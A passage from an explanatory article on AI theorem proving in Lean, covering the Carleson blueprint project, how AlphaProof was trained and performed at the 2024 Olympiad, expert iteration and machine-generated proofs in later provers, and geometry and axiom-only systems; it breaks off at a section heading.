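The fullest account of how people write and revise a blueprint comes from a project on Carleson's theorem. Lennart Carleson proved in 1966 that the Fourier series (a sum of simple waves) of a square-integrable periodic function converges to the function at almost every point. The project formalized a recent and much more general version. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 people wrote about 35,600 lines between June 2024 and July 2025.

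They started with a careful 30-page proof for experts in harmonic analysis, the field that studies such series. After a very brief attempt to formalize it directly, they decided they needed a blueprint, which eventually had 179 lemmas. The steps had to be small enough for a person from outside the field to understand each lemma from its own text and the items it cited. Only people who knew the field could write it this way, because they had to include arguments that experts normally leave out.

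Some of the missing detail was numerical. Analysts often prove that one quantity is at most C times another and don't care what C is. The blueprint gave every constant a value, so a small correction to one lemma could have forced changes in all the lemmas that depended on it. The formalizers avoided this by defining each constant in terms of earlier ones and calculating the values at the end. They could then try other choices without adjusting the proofs, and changing one constant reduced the final bound from 2 to the power 443a³ to 2 to the power 46a³, where a is a parameter of the space.

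Choosing a route was harder, and the experts sometimes chose badly. In Lean, anyone who manipulates an integral must also prove that it makes sense, which a paper usually takes for granted. To reduce this work, the planners restricted most of the argument to finite collections of sets. The restriction introduced new errors in edge cases and required an extra limiting argument. The formalizers went back to the standard definition of one important function. Even people who know the proof very well find it difficult to predict what will be easy in Lean.

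A planner also has to decide how general each lemma should be. The blueprint stated the real interpolation theorem, a standard tool in analysis, only in the form this proof required. The formalizers wanted a version that other projects could use, so they generalized it after writing about 5,000 lines and had to edit about 2,000 of them. Becker and colleagues think it would have been easier to plan the general version from the start. But generalizing takes time, and they kept the lemmas that nobody else was likely to need as narrow as the proof allowed.

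Most of the errors that were found had been introduced by the planners as they filled in details missing from the original paper. Gonthier, who had formalized the four color theorem, found one in the blueprint's definition of the "cubes" that divide up the space. Each cube has a scale, and the planners had assumed that the points in a cube determine its scale. But in a space with gaps, cubes of different scales can contain the same points. The fix was to record the scale as part of the cube.

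Formalizers could make most repairs themselves, but some repairs needed a harmonic analyst. One proof in the blueprint relied on two cubes overlapping, which did not follow from the lemma's hypotheses. The fix was to add the hypothesis that two related balls overlap, and to increase a constant. Lean could confirm that the new proof worked, but somebody had to come up with the extra hypothesis and make sure that it held where the main proof used the lemma.

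Zhu and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they gave much of the planning to AI. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, drafted a blueprint for a version of Taylor's theorem in several variables, and after some revisions an AI prover, Aristotle, proved all but three of its statements. Those three used Lean's ordinary derivative for functions on an interval, but they needed a derivative that ignores points outside the interval. Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the blueprint did not reliably fix the causes of failure, partly because Aristotle returned little more than a list of unproved statements. A person found the mistake, corrected the statements and proved what was left.

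## What did AlphaProof learn by itself, and what did people give it?

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof starts from a formal statement and has to find the whole proof without a blueprint. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students.

AlphaProof learned to prove theorems mostly from its own attempts. People supplied the problems it practiced on, the proofs it first learned from and the library it uses. At the Olympiad, they also translated the questions into Lean.

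### Four stages of training

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Self-play gave AlphaZero its practice material, because every game starts from a known position and the program always has an opponent of its own strength. Mathematics has no starting position, and statements generated at random are mostly false or uninteresting, so AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. It also needed some initial skill, because a prover that never succeeds gets no reward from Lean.

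In the first stage, pretraining, a network learned to predict text and code. The network has 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the dataset had 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), according to a supplement by Hubert and colleagues.

In the second stage, the network learned from 300,000 pairs from human proofs in Mathlib. Each pair consists of a proof state (the hypotheses and goal at one point in a proof) and the tactic the human author used there. The short proof of A ∧ B ∧ A would supply five pairs, the first containing that goal and the tactic `apply And.intro`. This stage took only 500 training steps of 4,096 pairs each, or about seven passes through the collection.

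The third stage produced the practice problems. Few problems are written in Lean, but many are written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the team trained a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, to translate problems into Lean. The model turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025), because it translated each problem in many different ways. It translated only the statements, so AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself.

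The last stage was reinforcement learning, with a tree search to find the proofs. The search starts from the statement. Each branch is a tactic, and it leads to the proof state that Lean returns after running that tactic. The network does two jobs here: it suggests tactics, six at a time, and it estimates how promising each state is. The search then has to choose between following up the best line so far and trying something it has neglected. AlphaZero's rule is to pick the move a, in state s, with the highest value of

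$$Q(s,a) \;+\; c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average result of trying that move so far, and P is the network's initial preference for it. N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s,a) counts how many of those visits tried the move, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a state 22 times. It tried one tactic 20 times, with an average of 0.6 and a preference of 0.7, which gives a score of about 0.76. It tried another twice, with an average of 0.5 and a preference of 0.3, which gives about 0.97. The search therefore tries the second tactic next, even though the first has the higher average. AlphaProof uses a similar rule.

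In a proof, unlike in chess, one move can create several positions, and the player has to win them all. `And.intro` does this when it splits a goal in two. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by the developer Julian Schrittwieser, explains that AlphaProof has a special kind of node for such tactics, which passes back the result of the hardest goal. If one goal looks easy and the other looks hopeless, AlphaProof scores the tactic as hopeless.

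When a search closes every goal and Lean accepts the proof, the proof becomes training data. Training on these proofs improves the network that guides later searches, which can then reach harder proofs. AlphaProof kept up to 60 million of its own pairs for training at a time, 200 times as many as people had supplied. This stage used about 4 billion training examples, some 2,000 times as many as the second stage. A tenth of them came from the Mathlib pairs, so AlphaProof kept training on human proofs throughout.

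Hubert and colleagues also decided how to divide the computing time among statements. A new statement got a search of 250 simulations, or trips down the search tree. Each failure raised the next budget by 17 percent, up to a limit of 16,000 simulations, which a statement would reach after about 27 failures. AlphaProof rarely practiced statements it had fully mastered, because they had a thousandth of the weight of those the settings label "interesting".

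### Why wrong translations did little harm

Nobody could check that each of the 80 million machine translations matched the original problem, but this mattered little for training, because a bad translation can still be a well-defined question with a correct answer. Suppose the problem is to prove that n² is greater than n for every whole number n above 1, and the translator leaves out "above 1". The resulting statement is false, and AlphaProof can prove its negation by pointing to n = 1, since 1² is not greater than 1. Lean can check that proof, and the network learns something about finding counterexamples. If the translator had written "above 5" instead, the statement would be true, and a proof of it would be just as valid.

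David Silver, a computer scientist who advised the project, said in a talk that the team was happy with a translation whether it was true or false. This account comes from a summary by Jason Rute, who researches AI for theorem proving, in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion on Zulip.

This only works if the system also tries to disprove statements, and AlphaProof spent half of its attempts on disproofs. Otherwise it would have spent more and more computing time on each false statement, looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Once AlphaProof disproved a statement, the statement's weight fell to zero and AlphaProof stopped practicing on it.

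AlphaProof does learn very little from some bad translations. If a translator introduces contradictory hypotheses, anything follows from them, and the proof may take one line. The weighting limits the damage, because AlphaProof soon learns to prove such a statement and is then rarely given it again. In effect, the training makes up for careless translation by using a huge number of problems and dropping the useless ones. This doesn't help in a contest, where a proof of a mistranslated statement earns no points.

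### From an exam question to a Lean theorem

For the 2024 Olympiad, people therefore did the translation by hand. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who had worked on the sphere eversion project, asked on Zulip whether AlphaProof had received something like this:

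```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {(α : ℝ) | ∀ (n : ℕ), 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ (∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋)}
    = _ := by
  sorry
```

The part in braces is the set of all real α that satisfy the condition. `Finset.Icc 1 n` is the list of whole numbers from 1 to n, `∑` adds up the rounded multiples, and `∣` means "divides". The underscore after the equals sign is a blank for the answer. Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team confirmed that this was right, apart from some extra code to stop AlphaProof from filling the blank with the wrong kind of object.

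Even a problem this short can be mistranslated. Lean has a second rounding function, which returns natural numbers and gives 0 for anything negative. If a translator used that one, every term of the sum would be 0 for negative α, so every negative number would satisfy the condition and the answer would change.

The next step was to find answers for the four of the six problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof. A reader in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025) quotes the team's account. The team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a publicly available model, hand-written examples and the ability to run Python, and had it generate hundreds of candidate answers. The right answer was among them for all four problems.

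Most candidates are easy to eliminate. "All integers" fails for Problem 1 because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. "Only zero" fails because α = 2 also works. The correct answer is the even integers. If α = 2k, the sum is k·n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. Timothy Gowers, who helped mark the solutions, explained that the system discarded many guesses by finding simple counterexamples like these, so the practice at disproving also helped in the exam. A person or program can then write the answer in the blank as `{α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}`, which leaves an ordinary theorem to prove.

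Lean would also accept a useless answer. If someone copied the left side of the equation into the blank, the proof would be immediate, because every set equals itself. A person has to decide what counts as an answer to an olympiad question.

Problem 6 required another choice from the translators, because it introduces a word of its own. As *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024) gives it, a function f from rational numbers to rational numbers is "aquaesulian" if, for all x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

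$$f(x+f(y)) = f(x)+y \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(f(x)+y) = x+f(y)$$

Contestants had to show that f(r) + f(−r) takes only a limited number of different values, and find the smallest limit that works for every such function. The answer is 2. To rule out 1, a solver needs an unusual function such as f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, for which f(r) + f(−r) is 0 if r is a whole number and −2 otherwise.

In normal Lean code, "aquaesulian" would be a separate definition. The translators instead wrote it into the theorem as a hypothesis, to give AlphaProof a single self-contained statement. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of olympiad problems in Lean, follows the same convention to match an older benchmark. *IMO Lean formalization conventions* criticizes the practice as artificial and recommends that AI systems learn to handle separate definitions, which they would need to do in ordinary use.

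### Learning during the exam

AlphaProof searched for proofs of the translated problems while also training on similar problems, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. For a single hard problem, the system generates millions of variants, tries to prove or disprove them, and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. It continues until it can solve the original problem.

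This gives the network something to learn from while it still fails at the original problem, because some of the millions of variants will be easy enough to solve. A variant of Problem 1 might ask only about values of α between 0 and 1. Let n be the first whole number for which nα is at least 1. The first n − 1 terms of the sum are then 0 and the last is 1, so the total is 1, which is not a multiple of n, and no α between 0 and 1 works. This brings the full problem much closer, because adding 2 to α changes the sum by n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. It is therefore enough to check an interval of length 2, and a slightly altered version of the same argument handles the rest of that interval.

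During this extra training, a quarter of the data came from Mathlib and AlphaProof's earlier training, so the system trained for one problem without losing its general skill.

Hubert and colleagues report how often AlphaProof solved past Olympiad problems with different amounts of computing. A TPU is Google's chip for running AI models, and a TPU-day is the computing one chip does in a day.

| Computing per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
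|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | tree search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | tree search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | test-time learning | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | test-time learning | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Test-time learning gave the best results, but it used at least 100 times as much computing as the longest tree search, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning. The gains also varied by subject. In algebra, 360 times more tree search added about 8 percentage points, and switching to test-time learning added about 15. In number theory, the longer search added about 23 points and the switch only 9. With either method, more computing helped much less in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, than in algebra or number theory.

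The gains are large enough to matter in a contest, but they take a lot of computation. The last row of the table corresponds to 250 chips working for two days on one problem.

### The 2024 result

AlphaProof took on the five problems that were not geometry. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, took on the geometry problem.

| Problem | Subject | Did contestants have to find an answer? | Solved by | Points |
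|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | yes | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | number theory | yes | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | combinatorics | no | neither | 0 |
| 4 | geometry | no | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | combinatorics | yes | neither | 0 |
| 6 | algebra | yes | AlphaProof | 7 |

The total was 28 points out of 42, at the top of the range for a silver medal. A gold medal required 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants earned one. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the contest. Gowers marked the solutions by the official rules with Joseph Myers, who had chaired the problem selection committee.

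Students at the contest had two sessions of four and a half hours each, while the AI systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Fermat project, asked on Zulip whether this could count as a silver medal, since the students would also have solved far more problems in three days. The extra time doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, so the result is still good evidence that AlphaProof could solve some very hard problems, but it is weaker evidence that AlphaProof was as good as a silver medalist.

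AlphaGeometry 2, a different kind of system that does not use Lean, solved the geometry problem and earned a quarter of the points. It works in a specialized language for geometry. Its language model suggests points and lines to add to the diagram, and a conventional program works out what follows from them. Problem 4 was to prove that two angles add up to 180 degrees. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point to form a right angle, which created several pairs of similar triangles that lead to the result. It found the proof in 19 seconds once people had translated the problem. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the system can solve 84 percent of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54 percent for the first version.

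The two problems that neither system solved were in combinatorics. In Problem 5, contestants have to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a snail can cross a board with hidden monsters. Gemini's guesses included the right number, so AlphaProof's difficulty was in proving it. It may have failed partly because such arguments are very long in Lean. A contestant can describe a strategy for the snail in a few sentences, but a formal proof has to define paths, boards and strategies and deal with every case. In November 2024 Myers wrote a Lean solution to Problem 5. He reported on Zulip that it was longer than any Olympiad solution then in the two main Lean collections. A few weeks later he finished a solution to Problem 3, which was longer still.

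### Whose ideas are in the proofs?

One of AlphaProof's shortest published proofs shows how much it relies on the library. In Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad, a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and contestants have to prove that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$$

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. The first uses a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, to show that the product of powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then remains to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) is less than 1. The second step proves this with `nlinarith`, a Mathlib tactic that looks for proofs of inequalities by multiplying known facts together. AlphaProof gives the tactic four hints, about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a.

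People had proved the inequality between means and written the tactic. AlphaProof selected this inequality, chose the numbers to put into it, and found hints that let the tactic succeed. These steps are a good part of what a human contestant would have to do, but without Mathlib each would have been a substantial project. In its announcement, Google DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib and wrote that AlphaProof would not have been possible without them.

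Other proofs look nothing like the human ones AlphaProof started from. Van Doorn read the beginning of its solution to Problem 2 of the 2024 contest and called the formal proofs "incredibly ugly". The solution opens with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. AlphaProof does the entire proof in the first case, and the step from one case to the next is trivial. The induction is pointless but harmless, and training did little to discourage such steps because the reward depended on whether Lean accepted the proof.

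Kim Morrison, a Mathlib developer, took the strange style as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from practising with Lean than from human proofs. The training figures are consistent with that, since nine tenths of the examples in the main stage came from the system's own searches. But style is only indirect evidence of where the mathematical ideas came from. A prover can find an argument by itself and still depend on human theorems at every step, as the 2020 proof does. The experts on the team also had to add comments to the published Olympiad solutions to help other people follow them.

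People also supplied the million training problems, and had already chosen questions that were interesting and could be solved with known techniques. Olympiad problems are an even narrower selection. Buzzard pointed out that they can all be solved with a small set of methods and never require calculus or group theory, whereas research mathematics can take months or years and often needs definitions that Lean's library lacked. Morrison was more optimistic and thought even an incomprehensible prover would help a mathematician who wants to know quickly whether a small lemma is true.

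### Olympiads since 2024

A year later, Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which did not use Lean. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its solutions in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate either. The IMO's graders found most of its solutions easy to follow. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal score with solutions in ordinary language. Formal methods had improved too. Aristotle, the prover that had trouble with Taylor's theorem, produced Lean proofs for five of the same six problems.

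In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA gives more detail in *Наздогнав людей* ("Caught up with humans", 2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, had to answer by a deadline, and sent their solutions to the Olympiad's organizers for marking. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the startup Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each.

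An AI system therefore no longer needs Lean to do well at the Olympiad, where there are only six problems and human graders can read every solution.

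## Do AI provers still need proofs written by people?

AlphaProof learned its first tactics from human proofs in Mathlib and kept training on them to the end. Later provers have relied much more on machine-written proofs, and several of their developers list no human-written formal proofs among their training data. These systems still depend heavily on human mathematics. They start from language models trained on a great deal of it, they practice mostly on problems that people wrote, and they use human definitions.

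### From imitation to expert iteration

GPT-f, an early prover from OpenAI, learned mainly by imitation. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained it on the main library of Metamath, a proof assistant in which every step is very small. They split the library's roughly 38,000 proofs into about three million steps, and the model learned to predict each step from the goal before it. The best version proved 56 percent of about 1,000 theorems held out of the training data, compared with 21 percent for the best earlier system.

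By imitating human proofs, a model can learn to do things that are hard to program. For example, a person writing a proof of 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath needs an intermediate value, 4 + 1, which doesn't appear in the goal. The proof then splits into 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. A program would have infinitely many intermediate values to try, but a model trained on thousands of human proofs can make a good guess.

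The supply of human proofs is limited, so Polu and Sutskever also retrained GPT-f on proofs it had found itself. This method is called expert iteration, and most provers now use some form of it:

1. The model attempts a large set of statements.
2. The proof assistant checks the attempts, and the training program keeps the proofs that pass.
3. The model trains on those proofs, usually together with the ones it started from.
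4. The improved model attempts the statements again and proves some that it could not prove before.

The simplest form of expert iteration discards failed attempts, whereas reinforcement learning also uses them, to make similar attempts less likely. Failures were useful for GPT-f. Two rounds of retraining on its own proofs raised its success rate only from 42.6 to 43.2 percent. The rate rose to 47.2 percent when the model was also trained to predict which goals it would fail to prove and used those predictions to guide its search.

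Machine-made proofs soon outnumber human ones. Suppose a model starts with 100 human proofs and 2,000 statements that nobody has proved in Lean:

| Round | New proofs found | Machine-made proofs in total | Human proofs | Machine-made share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 3 | 500 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

After three rounds, the human proofs make up only a tenth of the data, but without them the model might never have found its first proofs.

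In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) ran this process in Lean on about 25,000 statements from Mathlib. The first model in the series proved 17,390 of them. The ninth proved 19,476, and its proofs were shorter, averaging 4.0 tactics instead of 4.8. By then, more than 90 percent of the training data came from the model's own searches. The team still included the human proofs in every round because they found that repeating them helped.

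### Experiments with fewer human proofs

Polu and colleagues also tested whether a model can get from easy problems to hard ones without being shown how. They wrote a program that generated 5,600 inequalities, without proofs, by combining well-known ones such as Cauchy–Schwarz up to six layers deep. They added proofs for another 100 easy inequalities, all one layer deep, and then ran expert iteration.

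The model eventually proved six of the 800 inequalities at the deepest level. A second model, which kept searching but was never retrained, proved none of them. Expert iteration solved problems at a level of difficulty for which nobody had supplied an example. Six out of 800 is a very low success rate, though, and the model had trained on Mathlib's human proofs, so the experiment only tested whether it could do without human proofs of the hardest problems.

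An experiment with GPT-f suggests that a prover may need very few examples to learn a new skill. Adding two nine-digit numbers takes about 48 steps in Metamath. The larger version of GPT-f proved 12 percent of the test sums with no examples of such proofs, and 76 percent with 100 examples. A simple program had written all 100 by following the school method for addition.

A cleaner test would train the same prover twice, once with human formal proofs and once without. Neither experiment does that, and it would be hard to do now. Mathlib is public, so its proofs are very likely already in the training data of a language model trained on public code, even if the prover's developers add none later.

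### What recent provers train on

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, replaced human proofs with machine-made ones in training its models. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes a dataset of 8 million formal statements with proofs, which the company made by translating competition problems into Lean and having a model prove them. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained the next version on an improved form of this dataset and added reinforcement learning with feedback from Lean.

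For the version after that, the company wanted examples that combine a formal proof with the reasoning behind it. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) had a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, plan each proof in ordinary language and write the plan in Lean as a series of smaller claims, with `sorry` in place of each proof. A small prover then tried to prove the claims. The team picked problems that this prover could not solve whole but could solve in pieces, and joined the pieces into complete proofs. This gave them hundreds of examples, enough to begin reinforcement learning. The method resembles a blueprint, with machines doing both the planning and the proving.

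Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained two much smaller models, first on proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 generated for a large set of statements and then on proofs the models generated themselves. With 32 attempts per problem, their 8-billion-parameter model solved 84.6 percent of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection taken mostly from school competitions. It outperformed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which solved 82.4 percent.

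Kimina-Prover's developers worked in the opposite direction from DeepSeek. According to Ren and colleagues, the developers collected complete formal proofs and informal versions of them, and had general-purpose models fill in reasoning that could have led from one to the other.

ByteDance relied mostly on reinforcement learning. Its *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes training on formal statements, with hints or ordinary-language proofs added to some of the prompts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) adds textbook statements that the company had formalized, including some from the Graduate Texts in Mathematics series. Harmonic's Aristotle began as a pretrained language model and learned by expert iteration. Harmonic had too many statements to formalize by hand, so it built a system to translate them (*Aristotle*, 2025).

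Open provers from 2026 also rely on machine-generated proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) presents a 560-billion-parameter model trained on synthesized proof attempts and then by reinforcement learning. For *OProver*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) used existing open provers, and later OProver itself, to collect 6.86 million checked proofs of 1.77 million statements.

| Prover | First formal proofs | Later proofs | Statements |
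|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | initial demonstrations, and hundreds of proofs assembled from machine-proved pieces | its own | machine-translated problems, open collections, pieces of harder problems |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | its own, including corrected attempts | machine-translated problems, and easier or harder variants |
| Kimina-Prover | collected with informal versions | its own | competition problems, many of them machine-translated |
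| Seed-Prover | none listed | its own | open collections, problems formalized in-house, easier variants |
| Aristotle | none listed | its own | open and in-house collections, translated by machine |
| OProver | public Lean collections and other open provers | its own | public Lean collections, and problems found on the web and translated by machine |

"None listed" means only that the developers describe no separate set of starting proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2's training pipeline has no step that uses human formal proofs, but the prover could have indirectly learned anything its teacher learned from such proofs.

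OProver's results suggest that this kind of training was still producing gains in 2026. The larger version solved 84.7 percent of MiniF2F before expert iteration, 88.1 percent after one round and 93.3 percent after two. Ma and colleagues also tested what helps the model while it works on a problem. Normally it sees similar proofs that Lean has already accepted, and it can revise a failed attempt using Lean's error messages. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition, it solved 11.3 percent with both kinds of help, 7.0 percent without revision and 5.9 percent with neither, so revision helped more than the similar proofs did.

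### Why geometry needs no human proofs

Google DeepMind's first AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is the best example of a strong prover trained without human proofs. Its language model trained from scratch on about 100 million theorems that a program had generated along with their proofs.

A program like this draws a random diagram and applies a fixed list of geometric rules until they yield nothing new. It then picks one derived fact and works backward to find what the proof used. Suppose the diagram contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the midpoint M of BC. The sides of triangle ABM equal those of triangle ACM, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. The theorem is that if AB = AC, the angles at B and C are equal. M appears in the proof but not in the theorem, so it is an auxiliary point, which a solver would have to think of adding. The language model learns from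 many such examples which points to add.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of a set of 30 Olympiad problems. Many of these problems can be solved without a language model. Harmonic's geometry program, Yuclid, solves 17 of the 30 in about 0.4 seconds using only its rules, once it has the diagrams. On the other 13, it derives everything its rules allow without reaching a proof, usually because the diagram lacks a useful point.

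ByteDance's Seed-Geometry used the same approach on a larger scale, generating over 230 million problems in just over a week. It solved 43 of the 50 Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, one more than AlphaGeometry 2. But it relied more on people than the first AlphaGeometry did. It started with a language model already trained on code and mathematics, and it used statistics from more than 20 years of olympiads to help choose which diagrams to generate.

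Geometry suits this method unusually well. A diagram has a limited number of points, so a program can derive every fact its rules allow, and any diagram it can draw yields true theorems. The vocabulary is small and doesn't change from problem to problem. Most of mathematics has no short list of rules that settles so many questions, and a difficult proof may need a new lemma or definition instead of another point in the diagram. People also chose the rules and the vocabulary, and translated the Olympiad problems into that vocabulary.

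### Starting from the axioms

Minimo, a research system from Stanford and KTH in Stockholm, starts with even less. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave it only the axioms of a subject and a language model with random initial parameters. The model had seen no proofs, theorems or ordinary text.

Minimo must generate its own practice problems. An untrained model would normally write nonsense, so the system restricts each choice to symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. After "0 + n =", for example, it allows only expressions for numbers. The statements are therefore well-formed even before training, though many are false. The same model then searches for proofs, and training teaches it both to prove statements and to generate better ones.

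The best statements for training the model are hard but provable. In arithmetic, 0 = 0 is too easy to teach the model much, and 0 + n = n + 1 is false. The statement 0 + n = n may be about right early in training, because proving it from the usual definition of addition requires induction. Once the model can prove such statements easily, it needs harder ones.

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. In all three, it improved at finding proofs and at inventing true, challenging statements. This shows that a prover can get started without any human proofs or statements. But these three subjects are narrow and have few axioms, so the results are far from showing that the same method could solve Olympiad problems. A larger subject has far more statements to choose from, and some that are hard to prove are not worth proving.

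Some provers train on both machine-generated statements and ones written by people. Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover, which Ren and colleagues describe, generates statements closely related to ones already in its training set. It solved 67.6 percent of MiniF2F with 25,600 attempts per problem, compared with 64.7 percent for an earlier Goedel prover of the same size. This approach is less independent of human problems than Minimo's, but it keeps the prover's practice relevant to the problems people want solved.

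### The human mathematics in pretraining

Unlike Minimo, nearly all the strongest provers start from a language model trained on human writing. Polu and Sutskever measured how this earlier training affected GPT-f. All the versions in the table below have about 700 million parameters and were trained on the same formal proofs. The last two were trained first on general web text, then on more specialized material.

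| Pretraining | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| none | 31.6% |
| general web text | 39.6% |
| general web text, then code | 41.6% |
| general web text, then code, mathematics papers and an online mathematics forum | 42.6% |

Pretraining added 11 percentage points, more than the two rounds of expert iteration that followed. Eight of those points came from general web text, though some of that text would have been mathematics. The models are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones, but the results show that a prover can learn a good deal from human writing that contains no formal proofs.

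Developers now deliberately use mathematics written in ordinary language. Harmonic designed Aristotle to draw on ordinary-language proofs, which are far more plentiful than formal ones. Seed-Prover 1.5 first has a language model write a proof in ordinary language, then turns it into a Lean outline and proves the parts. OProver's additional pretraining was meant to prepare it for Lean, but 40 percent of that stage was general mathematical material and only 30 percent was Lean.

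By 2026, general-purpose models could write difficult formal proofs without further training. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system of agents that plan a proof, check the plan, write the proof in Lean, and revise the plan when they get stuck. With no fine-tuning, the system proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 11 of them after extensive reinforcement learning. By September, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems had reported solving all 672 problems in PutnamBench. One of them used DeepSeek V4, a general-purpose model.

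These results make it much less impressive that a prover was trained without formal proofs written by people. A general-purpose model may have trained on textbooks, research papers and Mathlib, and its developer may also have used Lean for reinforcement learning. But pretraining isn't enough. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of provers, DeepSeek-V3.2, an older general-purpose model, solved only 5.8 percent of PutnamBench with 32 attempts per problem. Li and colleagues attribute much of their own result to how their agents plan and revise.

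### Proofs, statements and definitions

A prover can depend on people for proofs, statements or definitions. For example, a model can easily prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, and it could also come up with that statement by varying a similar one about products. But it can do neither until someone has defined "even".

Formal proofs are the easiest of these to replace, because Lean can check machine-made ones. Statements are harder to replace, but they take people less work to write than proofs do. Polu and colleagues formalized the statements of 327 competition-style problems without writing proofs, and their model proved 100 of them. Machines now do most of the translating of statements into formal language, and they make many mistakes. Lin and colleagues report that when people examined a sample of unsolved statements from one public collection, over 80 percent were wrong translations.

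People also influence what provers practice by choosing which problems to write down. About 60 percent of OProver's statements are algebra. Roughly three quarters are at high-school level or below, and fewer than 5 percent are at graduate level. A model can invent variants of these problems, but the variants will mostly cover the same subjects.

Definitions become more important as the mathematics gets more advanced. Seed-Prover 1.5, which can search Mathlib while it works, made one or two searches per attempt on Putnam problems but about ten on FATE-H, a set of problems at the level of honors and graduate courses. Harmonic found that Aristotle had difficulty with definitions that came with only a few basic lemmas, because it had to build everything else from those lemmas. Retraining on its own attempts helped it learn to use such definitions.

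Expert iteration cannot teach a model to choose good definitions in the same way, because Lean has no test for them.

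## Can AI formalize a long proof without human mathematicians?

A prover that solves olympiad problems works on one statement at a time, using terms that are already defined. To formalize a long proof, an AI system also has to write new definitions, split the argument into lemmas, state each one correctly and keep them all consistent. In August 2026, AI agents did this for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The only Lean that people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. But the agents relied heavily on existing work by mathematicians, including Mathlib, two earlier formalization projects and a long exposition of the proof.

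### From one theorem to 26 textbooks

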